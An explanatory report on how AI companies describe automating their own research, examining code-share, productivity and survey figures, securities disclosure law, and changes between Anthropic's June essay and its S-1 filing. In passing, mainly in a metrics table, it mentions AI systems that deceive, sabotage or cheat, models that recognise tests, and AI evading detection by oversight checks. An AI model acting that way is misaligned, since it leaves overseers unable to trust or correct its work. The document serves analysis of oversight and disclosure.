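# Should AI companies' claims about automating their own development be held to disclosure standards?

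## What AI companies claim about automating their own research

AI research automation means using AI systems to develop AI, from writing code to choosing and running experiments. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable models, all do this. Their executives describe it on earnings calls, in blog posts and in interviews, and in 2026 such statements also appeared in securities filings, when Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. Some of the statements contain figures, but many are forecasts, impressions or warnings, which American law treats very differently from figures.

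*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into finding and ranking research ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing code and collecting data), running them, and analysing the results. It counts any use of AI to carry out part of this sequence as automation. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the record of a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, counts any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development. A tool that writes half of a laboratory's code but saves nobody any time would be automation under the first definition but not the second. This difference matters because companies mostly publish figures on how much work AI does, while investors and governments mostly want to know how much faster the research goes.

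### Why outsiders care

Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, argued in August 2026 that the industry's trillion-dollar spending on AI infrastructure is a bet on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. According to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*, Sekhon also admitted that today's revenue cannot justify the spending. If he is right, a company's progress in automating its own research is a large part of what its shareholders are paying for.

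Governments and the public have a stake in how fast AI advances, and Chan and colleagues point out that the order in which abilities arrive may matter as much as the speed. Automation could bring defensive tools sooner, or weapons-related abilities before safeguards exist, and safety research may prove harder to speed up because its results are harder to measure. The size of the acceleration is disputed. Participants in the Georgetown workshop who held strong views expected either rapid movement towards very high automation or slower progress that levels off early. Some observers regard automating AI research as mundane, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages. The workshop participants still broadly agreed that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI-driven improvements compound very quickly, is possible and deserves preparation now.

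Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight that AI development needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could widen the gap, since fewer people would be reviewing more output, some of it hard to understand. It could also narrow the gap, because AI agents leave detailed logs and can help with the reviewing. Oversight is even harder for people outside the companies. Researchers often begin using a new model before its public release, which is called internal deployment, so Toner and colleagues warn that an enormous acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating in the world. They found that evidence about automation depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

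### Five kinds of claim

The most useful way to sort these voluntary statements is by what would make them false. They fall into five kinds: measured facts about the present, staff estimates, targets or forecasts, risk warnings, and vague descriptions.

A measured present fact is a claim about something the company has counted, and it is false if the count is wrong. The best-known example is Alphabet's code share, the percentage of a company's new or merged code that AI wrote. Fortune (2024) reported that Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Alphabet and its subsidiary Google, said on an October 2024 earnings call that AI generated more than a quarter of new code at Google. In April 2026, Pichai put the share of new code that was "AI-generated and approved by engineers" at 75%, up from half the previous autumn, in Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), a post about the company's cloud computing conference.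 He added that agents and engineers together had finished one complex code migration six times faster than engineers alone could have managed a year earlier. That is also a measurement, but of a single job that Google picked, and Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) described such time comparisons as "pretty impossible to fact-check".

Six months later, in October 2026, Pichai said that the share of code written by AI was no longer a relevant measure at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality (Fraga, 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*). He may well be right, since that share is a poor guide to how fast research moves. But the episode also illustrates how little prevents a company from voluntarily reporting a figure while it is flattering and dropping it when it no longer is.

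Measured facts can also change meaning when others report them. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a post dated 6 September, OpenAI reported that its research organization was using "3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labor". OpenAI counted every eight hours of agent running time as one workday, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end contributes a full workday. Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as "more than three days of research output" for each day that humans work, a much stronger claim that OpenAI had not made.

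Staff estimates reflect what employees believe about the help they get from AI. OpenAI wrote in the September post that its data was consistent with a common impression inside the company that "agentic tools are meaningfully accelerating research progress". A successful machine learning researcher at the Georgetown workshop said that on well-chosen tasks AI models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Such statements can be honest but mistaken. To show that one was false for the purposes of fraud, a critic would generally need evidence that the staff did not believe it or that the company misreported what they said.

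Some claims are targets or forecasts. In a livestream in October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. In the September 2026 post, OpenAI said it had met the first target by its own measurements and was "making strong progress" towards the automated researcher. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Engadget covered the announcement in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

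So a forecast became a claim about the present, and how much it asserts depends on the definition. OpenAI supported the claim with real and fairly detailed data. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Experiments per active experimenter had reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI noted that its computing supply had also grown a great deal since then. Agents were succeeding more often at the tasks researchers gave them. But more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output. OpenAI also cautioned that the overall pace of progress would probably lag behind these measures. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that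 the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result itself. The announcement could still be true, but outsiders cannot independently check whether OpenAI met its goal.

Risk warnings describe harm that might follow. OpenAI wrote, again in September 2026, that "we do not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement in systems that reliably follow human intentions. Kahn reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay the same day arguing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep developing at top speed for much longer. Such warnings are sincere as far as anyone can tell, but they are hard to classify because a company that warns about the dangers of self-improving AI also implies that it may be close to having it.

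The last type of claim is a vague characterization, which credits AI without giving any number or test. Google's April post is full of these, such as "Our engineers are orchestrating fully autonomous digital task forces". Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, made a more significant one in an interview published on 29 November 2026. He described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The company had released four versions of its Gemini 4 model between 13 October and 18 November, an unusually fast run. Faisal (2026) noted in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu stopped short of claiming that the process runs on its own. It is hard to say what would disprove a statement like his, because a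 "major factor" could mean that AI halved the development time or that it took over some tedious debugging.

In practice, companies mix these kinds of claims. OpenAI's September post contains all five, sometimes within a single paragraph, so a court or regulator would have to go through it sentence by sentence.

### Reasons to overstate and to understate

A company can gain by making its automation sound more advanced than it is, because money and people are moving towards firms that promise self-improving AI. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that Richard Socher's startup Recursive Superintelligence had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue it, and that Lilian Weng had left Thinking Machines Lab, a company she co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. When Pichai first gave a figure for the share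 of code generated by AI in 2024, Fortune noted that some critics were already accusing technology companies of "blowing AI smoke on earnings calls".

Companies also have reasons to understate automation, though these get less attention. Chan and colleagues observe that data on automation could help policymakers decide what reports to require and whether to mandate minimum levels of human involvement. A company that reports very high automation therefore gives policymakers a reason to regulate it. It may also trigger its own safety rules. Google DeepMind has a voluntary policy that sets "critical capability levels" (CCLs), thresholds at which a model calls for stronger safeguards, and two of them concern the automation and acceleration of AI research. The model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a technical summary released with the model in October 2026, listed both as "CCL not reached", according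 to the forecasting company FutureSearch. About six weeks later, Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement for the Gemini 4 releases.

Both statements may be true. A threshold for dangerous automation should be well above the point where AI becomes useful to researchers, so an executive can fairly call a tool important long before it reaches that threshold. But one statement addressed safety and the other explained commercial success, and "major factor" is too vague for an outsider to check against a threshold. OpenAI's post has a similar tension, because the company reported three days of agent effort for each human day but stressed that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

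### What the law asks of such statements

A disclosure standard sets what a company must tell outsiders, or how accurate and complete any statements it makes must be, and makes someone answerable for errors. American securities law requires listed companies to file regular reports on set subjects, but none of the standard forms specifically requires them to report the share of their code written by AI. Companies can usually stay silent about it without liability. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that a pure omission does not violate the part of the main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements. A half-truth, which is literally true but misleading because of what it leaves out, can violate it.

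That rule is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It prohibits false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of any security. A fact is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to care about it. The rule covers shares of private companies, such as those an AI startup sells to a venture fund or buys back from its employees. The SEC used it in 2018 against Theranos, a blood-testing company that never listed its shares. Investors who bought or sold can also sue, but unlike the SEC, they must prove that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it.

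A plaintiff suing under Rule 10b-5 must prove scienter, which means intent to deceive or, in most courts, serious recklessness. The Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that carelessness is not enough. For example, a company might announce a code share of 80% when the true figure is 60%, because an engineer wrongly counted automatically generated files. The executives did not commit fraud if they honestly and reasonably believed the number, but they could be liable if they had a dashboard showing 60% or had no basis for the figure. Private investors must also set out facts pointing strongly to scienter at the start of the case, normally before they can demand internal documents. This is difficult in this field because the company holds nearly all the evidence.

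Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is much stricter, but it applies only to the registration statement, which a company files before selling shares to the public (Form S-1 for most first offerings). If the statement contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission when it takes effect, people who bought the registered shares can sue, and the company is liable without proof of intent. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot. The engineer's counting error, which would not make the company liable under Rule 10b-5, could cost the company a great deal of money if the inflated figure appeared in an S-1 and investors would have cared about it.

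Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act covers deceptive claims to customers. The Commission asks whether a claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their choices, and it need not prove intent. Only the Commission can sue under this section. Pichai's 75% figure shows why the audience matters. He gave the earlier figure to investors on an earnings call, but he gave this one in a post promoting Google's cloud services, as an example of the company being "customer zero" for its own technology. That makes the number partly an advertisement for the coding tools.

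The same words therefore carry a different legal risk in a blog post than in a filing. The chief executive, the senior financial officers and a majority of the directors must sign a registration statement, and SEC staff can review it and demand changes before any shares are sold. Nobody has to sign a blog post, and Section 11 does not normally apply to one. Rule 10b-5 still can, because courts have long applied it to press releases and other public statements that investors could be expected to rely on. The connection to a sale of securities is easy to show for a listed company such as Alphabet, but harder when a company without listed shares writes for the general public.

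OpenAI described its September post as an attempt to inform the public and encourage a norm of disclosure. But a legislator or safety researcher who relied on a misleading figure in such a post would have no claim under Rule 10b-5 or Section 11, which protect people who trade in securities, or under Section 5, which concerns customers. Protecting the public's interest in the pace and oversight of AI research would require a separate reporting duty. OpenAI supports one, writing in the same post that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI".

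## What the published figures measure

A duty to track progress towards recursive self-improvement, like the one OpenAI supports, would require a way to measure that progress. Most figures published so far are one of five measures: code share, output multiple, staff estimates of speed-up, spending on AI compared with pay, and progress multiple. The progress multiple is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would without AI's help. It is the hardest to measure because nobody can observe the same company building the same model without AI. The other four are easier to collect, but each can rise steeply while progress speeds up only a little.

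### Code share

To calculate the share of its code written by AI, a company has to decide what counts as written by AI and what total to divide it by. Google engineers published an unusually clear formula in *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024), which reported that AI was completing 50% of code characters. They divided the characters that engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the sum of those characters and the ones that engineers typed, leaving out pasted text. If an engineer accepts 400 characters, types 400 and pastes 800 from an older file, the share is 50% under this formula but 25% if the total includes pasted text. Google engineers have also used a version that includes pasted passages of under 1,000 characters.

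That post appeared in June 2024, four months before Pichai put the share at more than a quarter. Google's use of AI is unlikely to have halved in that time, so the two figures almost certainly had different definitions. The wording has kept changing since. On the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said that coding agents wrote about 50% of "our code", Computer Weekly reported. Taken literally, that would include everything Google had written in more than two decades. She presumably meant new code, but investors can't confirm that from her wording.

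The numerator is just as flexible. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke in April 2026 of code that the company's models were "authoring or co-authoring". A file in which a model rewrote one function out of twenty might count in full under that description. The figure also depends on which code the company counts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains in a footnote that the company's measured share covers lines merged into production, while its leaders' higher public estimates include scripts and experimental code.

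The share of code written by AI leaves out researchers' other work, such as choosing problems and interpreting results, and the time spent checking the code. If reviewing AI's code takes as long as writing it used to, the share could reach 100% without saving any time. In June 2026, when AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code, the company judged that its Mythos 5 model was still "well below the capability level of our human engineers" at automated AI research.

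### Output multiple

An output multiple compares the amount of work people produce now with the amount in an earlier period. The most common version counts lines of code per engineer. The multiple can depend heavily on the baseline, which companies and journalists are often careless about. Anthropic's essay gives the baseline for its eightfold increase as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another, while *RSI Is the New AGI* gives it as the first quarter of 2023. Output per engineer rose during 2025, so an average that includes that year is a higher baseline than 2024 alone.

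AI can also inflate the count by writing longer code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, looked at ten developers who had done some tasks with AI and some without. They added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, although the models dated from early 2025. Kwa also pointed to code that works but hardly matters, such as code for a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, which people at METR now produce because it takes almost no effort. The number of engineers in the calculation can also change. Anthropic divides by everybody who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so the average would fall if its sales staff started contributing code and rise if occasional contributors stopped.

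Outsiders can sometimes estimate output themselves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It used three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to produce each merged change by hand. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced more than an estimated 24 hours' worth of unassisted work on 8% of the days they worked, up from 2% a year earlier.

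These estimates improve on counting lines of code because the models were told to judge difficulty as well as length. But for a typical code change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the results as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something simpler. The method also works only where the code is public, which excludes most of the research relevant to this report.

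### Staff estimates of speed-up

Surveys ask employees how much AI helps compared with working without it, and the answer depends on which work they have in mind. METR (2026) illustrated this with an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and making code changes. Before AI, a document took one hour and a code change took five, so the engineer produced four documents and four-fifths of a code change per day. AI cuts the time for a code change to one hour, and the engineer now produces four of each.

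A day's work from before AI would now take 4.8 hours instead of eight, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. A day's work with AI would once have taken 24 hours, a speed-up of three times. An employer would care more about how much the value of a day's work has grown. If value is the square root of documents multiplied by code changes, a day's work is now worth about 2.2 times as much. METR argues that if people divide their time sensibly, the gain in value normally falls between the two speed-ups. Tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks", push up the highest figure. An earlier survey of Anthropic staff found that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have happened.

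METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. The sample was far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR also examined seven people who had reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

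*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against trusting self-reports. It describes a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

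The slowdown was measured with tools that are now long out of date, so it no longer applies, but people may still misjudge how much AI speeds them up. METR (2025) wrote that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust lesson than the claim that AI slows developers down.

METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. This time, AI appeared to help. Tasks took 18% less time among the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). METR called the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks that forbade AI. METR had also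 cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

The people and tasks that AI helps most were therefore the most likely to be missing, and METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower limit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, raises the estimated overall speed-up from about 6% to about 20% by using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI. METR is now considering other designs, including shorter and better-paid experiments and ones that assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Companies could run such trials on their own researchers, but they would have to take AI away from some of them for a while, and would lose more work by doing so as the tools improve.

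A survey result is also hard to interpret if nobody outside the company knows the question. Anthropic reported that technical staff put their productivity gain from its Mythos Preview model at around fourfold. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt complained that this claim had several possible meanings. It could mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. It could also mean that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking, which is a far stronger claim. Greenblatt guessed that the speedup in this stronger sense was about 1.55 times.

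### Spending on AI compared with pay

As AI takes over work from people, a laboratory will probably spend relatively more on computing and less on salaries. Chan and colleagues propose tracking this with the "capital share", the cost of computing for research and development divided by all research and development spending. This is one of the easier measures to audit because accountants already have the numbers and tax rules supply a standard definition of research spending.

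A rise in the capital share is also easy to mistake for automation. A laboratory that spends $800 million on computing and $200 million on pay has a capital share of 80%. If it doubles the computing budget for one larger training run, the share rises to 89%, even though AI has not taken over any tasks. Higher chip prices or wasteful spending on computing would have the same effect.

Figures are more useful when they separate the computing that a company's own agents use from the computing that trains new models. OpenAI's September figure for the median researcher's daily use of AI comes closer to doing this because it leaves out training. But it reflects customer prices, so a price cut would lower it even if researchers used as much AI as before. Neither figure measures what the company gets from its spending.

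### From faster work to faster progress

AI can write a large share of a company's code while research progress stays modest, because writing code is only part of research. If AI makes 60% of the work on a project ten times faster and leaves the other 40% unchanged, a project that used to take 100 days now takes 46, with 40 spent on the unchanged part and six on the rest. That is about 2.2 times faster. Even if AI did its 60% instantly, the project would be only 2.5 times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic wrote that it had run into the same limit when its engineers began producing more code than their colleagues could easily review.

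This calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but they would do more of whatever had become faster to do. Kwa allowed for that when estimating how an eightfold rise in code affects a researcher's total output. In the simplest version of the model, output rises by a factor of *M* to the power *β*, where *M* is the factor by which code increased and *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If they spent half their time coding, output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

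Kwa's estimate hardly changed under different assumptions about how easily code can substitute for other work. The verbosity of AI's code mattered more. If AI's code is 1.83 times as long as a person's for the same function, and AI helps less with the most important code, the estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa settled on about 2.5, but presented this as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with.

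Research also needs computing power, since somebody has to test a promising idea before building it into a model. If a laboratory's chips are already busy around the clock, faster researchers will mostly create a longer queue. Greenblatt's rough formula for the speed of research is

(speed-up of staff)^0.55 × (growth in computing for experiments)^0.45

With computing held constant, the 2.2-fold speed-up in the example makes research about 1.53 times as fast. Greenblatt also attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which do not speed up just because staff work faster. The progress multiple is then two-thirds of 1.53 plus one-third, or about 1.36. So a tenfold gain on most of the work raises the pace of progress by about 36%. The same calculation reduces Kwa's 2.8 to about 1.5.

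These exponents are informed guesses. Greenblatt considers staff exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the progress multiple in the example between about 1.2 and 1.5. Experts disagree much more about larger gains. Greenblatt estimated that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast, while Anthropic's estimate implied that they would have to work about forty times as fast. Two companies with identical survey results could therefore honestly publish very different progress multiples.

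The alternative is to measure progress directly, but researchers do not agree on which measure to use. Earlier work often used perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) rejected it because it misses improvements that come after the main training, such as those behind reasoning models. The study instead used a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the economic value of different models.

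For Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into one index and compared its recent rate of improvement with the earlier rate. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the company divided the two periods. This ratio can't be treated as a progress multiple without evidence of how much of the change is due to AI. Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human work, but it could not publish the details outsiders would need to judge that conclusion.

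### The fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues responded to these weaknesses with fourteen metrics covering the extent of automation, the pace of AI progress, and human oversight. They also rated how feasible each would be to collect.

| Metric | What it records | Feasibility | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI research tests | Scores on tasks such as replicating a paper | High | Real research is messier |
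| 2. People and AI compared | Results of human, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Moderate | Results depend on the people's skill |
| 3. Oversight drills | Share of staged sabotage that company checks catch | Low to moderate | Staged sabotage may be unrealistic |
| 4. Misalignment tests | Tendency of models to deceive, sabotage or cheat | High | Models may recognize a test |
| 5. Computing efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Causes are hard to separate |
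| 6. Staff views | Reported use of AI and gains from it | High | Answers are subjective |
| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Low to moderate | Staff may understate it |
| 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity | Moderate | Time is a poor guide to output |
| 9. Defects in AI's work | Share of outputs with errors, by level of review | Low to moderate | Some errors escape everyone |
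| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | Low to moderate | AI may evade detection |
| 11. Researcher headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Funding and hiring conditions also matter |
| 12. Uses of computing | Split between training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Moderate to high | Companies may classify uses differently |
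| 13. Capital share | Computing as a share of research spending | High | Larger training runs also raise it |
| 14. Permission lists | Actions AI may take, and the approval each needs | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from the rules |

The metrics that are easiest to collect use what companies already have, such as test results, survey systems and accounts. The four with the lowest ratings all concern oversight. To count defects in AI's work, for instance, a company must label which outputs came from AI and track those outputs long enough for defects to appear. If companies chose which metrics to publish, they would probably start with the easy ones, and outsiders would learn more about how much work AI does than about how well anyone checks it.

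Chan and colleagues say that no single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly, so the metrics work best in combination. If AI plays a growing part in important decisions while defects in its work become more common, that is more worrying than either trend alone. Some metrics can move in an unexpected direction. For example, a laboratory might hire more researchers as automation advances, because each becomes more valuable while some essential work still needs a person.

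The remaining human work makes all of these metrics harder to interpret. AI could take over nearly every task while progress remained limited by one that people still had to do, such as setting the direction of research. The metrics would then show very high automation and little acceleration. If AI later learned that task too, progress might speed up dramatically, but the metrics would barely change. Many of them also record automation only after it has happened, which leaves less time to respond.

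Because companies would collect most of the data themselves, Chan and colleagues want independent organizations to corroborate the results. They also suggest sharing some figures only with auditors or officials.

### What a figure needs before anyone can check it

An outsider can check a figure only if the company gives its definition, denominator, period and method. The SEC asks for much the same in its guidance on company metrics. Pichai's 75% figure was partly defined: it covered only code that engineers had approved. The definition does not specify whether Google counted characters or lines, or whether it reclassified AI-written code as human-written after an engineer edited it. The denominator could include or exclude pasted text, test scripts and files generated by ordinary software. The period might be a week in April or the whole previous quarter.

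The method covers how the company identifies code that came from AI, for example from editor logs or engineers' own labels, and what it does with code of unknown origin. If the method changes, the company should recalculate the earlier figures so that a new way of counting isn't mistaken for a trend. For a claim about speed, readers also need to know what the comparison without AI was and, if the number comes from a survey, the exact question, how many people answered and how the company chose them. The spread of answers is useful too, since a few answers of thirty can raise the average to four.

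A checkable claim about the share of code written by AI might read: "AI agents wrote 75% of the lines that engineers merged into our production code between January and March 2026, according to editor logs. We left out automatically generated files and counted lines of unknown origin as human-written." An auditor with access to the logs could confirm or refute that claim in a few days.

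## How Anthropic's claims changed when it filed to sell shares

In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the automation of its research to the general public in an essay, *When AI builds itself*. It did so again for investors in October and November, in a registration statement that carried much stricter liability for errors.

The company was working on the essay and the share filing at about the same time. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1 to the SEC, a process that lets SEC staff review a draft before the public sees it. The essay came out three days later.

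### The June essay

In the essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that the company was handing a growing share of AI development to AI, and that this trend could end in a system able to design its own successor. They gave three main figures. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before its coding tool, Claude Code, launched in February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The fourfold gain staff reported from Mythos Preview was the median answer in a March survey of 130 people on the research teams.

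Favaro and Clark qualified all three. They called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" and thought the real gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. The 80% figure was probably too low, because Anthropic's system for attributing code misses some of Claude's lines and the other 20% includes files that ordinary software generated.

If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining 20% is still 1.6 times the engineer's entire 2024 output. Engineers who had handed most of their coding to Claude were surely not also writing 60% more code by hand than before. Either machines wrote much of the remainder too, or the two figures count different code.

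The essay also included evidence about research itself. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic cautioned that the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is and does not mean real training runs are 52 times faster.

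In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

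Anthropic tested models' judgment on 129 moments chosen because a researcher had made a mistake. It showed the models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. Choosing the moments this way heavily favours the models. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a good move, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time.

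Readers got sample sizes, methods and some unflattering results, which is more than most companies offer. But they still had to trust Anthropic's data and, in some tests, Claude's grading of its own work.

### Sincerity and marketing

Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of a pause, and expected Anthropic to slow down or stop if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) overstated this as a call for an industry-wide pause, and noted that it came just as Anthropic prepared to go public. The Decoder called the real productivity gain unclear, but its headline used the looser estimate by Anthropic's leaders, over 90% of code, instead of the measured 80%.

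*RSI Is the New AGI* reported that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the essay. The essay could easily have contained both. Anthropic planned to discuss recursive self-improvement with lawmakers in the following months, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), and evidence that worries lawmakers may also attract investors.

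Before a company publicly files to sell shares, American law restricts publicity that could increase demand for them, so the 1 June announcement was only a few formal sentences long and stressed that it was not an offer. But companies can generally keep publishing ordinary information about their work, and the essay did not mention the share sale.

Sceptics also had in mind an earlier claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called it "absolutely true" that AI was writing 90% of the company's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put AI's share of merged lines in late 2025 at more like 50%. The share would be closer to 90% only if the count included all useful code, such as scripts that somebody runs once.

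### The figures in the filing

Anthropic made its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) public on 26 October and amended it on 2, 10 and 17 November. The passages on automation changed, and the statement opens with the standard notice that its contents are incomplete and may change.

| Subject | Essay, June | Filings, October and November |
|---|---|---|
| Code share | Over 80% of merged code | 90% |
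| Code per engineer compared with 2024 | 8 times | Reportedly 35 times, later over 45 times |
| "Closing the loop" | A possible future stage, dated "20XX?" | A central part of the business plan |
| Noticing faster progress | Anthropic might lack the tools to tell | It might notice late, later changed to say that it had |
| Safety threshold for faster progress | Not mentioned | "May imminently" be met, later met |
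| Slowing down | If other leading developers verifiably do so | Needs action across the industry |

The day after the filing, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported the new code share in its headline ("90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude"). A rise from just over 80% in May to 90% by the autumn would be unsurprising, but Anthropic's leaders had also long used 90% for a broader count that included scripts and experiments. An investor comparing the two documents would need to know whether Claude was writing more of the code or Anthropic was counting more kinds of code.

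The change in code per engineer is harder to explain. The essay's eightfold figure was for the second quarter of 2026, while the filings reportedly gave 35 times the 2024 level and then more than 45 times. If all three figures start from 2024, a different baseline can't explain the gap. Growth could, but it would have to be much faster than before. Output took about 18 months to rise eightfold, doubling every six months. To go from eight times the 2024 level to 45 times in about five months, it would have to double every two months.

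Some of that growth is probably real. Ten days before the filing, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) reported in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Individual employees also produced more as they adopted new tools. But they could not keep up with the results, since even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

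The figures may also describe different engineers. Favaro and Clark said the eightfold rise applied to engineers "on average" in one place and to "the typical engineer" in another. Suppose nine engineers each merge eight times as much code as in 2024, while the tenth runs many agents and merges 378 times as much. The median increase is eightfold, and the mean is 45-fold. Counting scripts as well as merged code would widen the gap. The figures form a trend only if Anthropic calculated them all in the same way.

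The calculation applied to the essay gives an even odder result here. If output per engineer is 45 times its 2024 level and Claude wrote 90% of it, the remaining 10% is four and a half times what an engineer produced in 2024. For engineers to write no more code than they did then, Claude would have to write almost 98% of it. "Above 90%" is compatible with 98%, but people's share of the code is five times as large at 90% as at 98%.

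### From a possible future to a business plan

The filing also changed the role of recursive self-improvement. The final stage in the essay's timeline of AI development was "Closing the loop", in which Claude continuously improves itself. Favaro and Clark wrote that this was "not inevitable", and that more time to prepare for it would probably be good.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, says that closing the loop became "the core business plan" in the S-1. It also reports Anthropic's claim that the company would lose to its rivals if it did not succeed. The strong wording partly reflects the form of the document, since companies use the risk factors in an S-1 to tell investors what could happen if their plans fail, which makes any ambition sound like a necessity. Still, the S-1 contained important new information. Readers of the essay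 had already learned that self-improving AI might arrive, but not that Anthropic's competitive position might depend on it.

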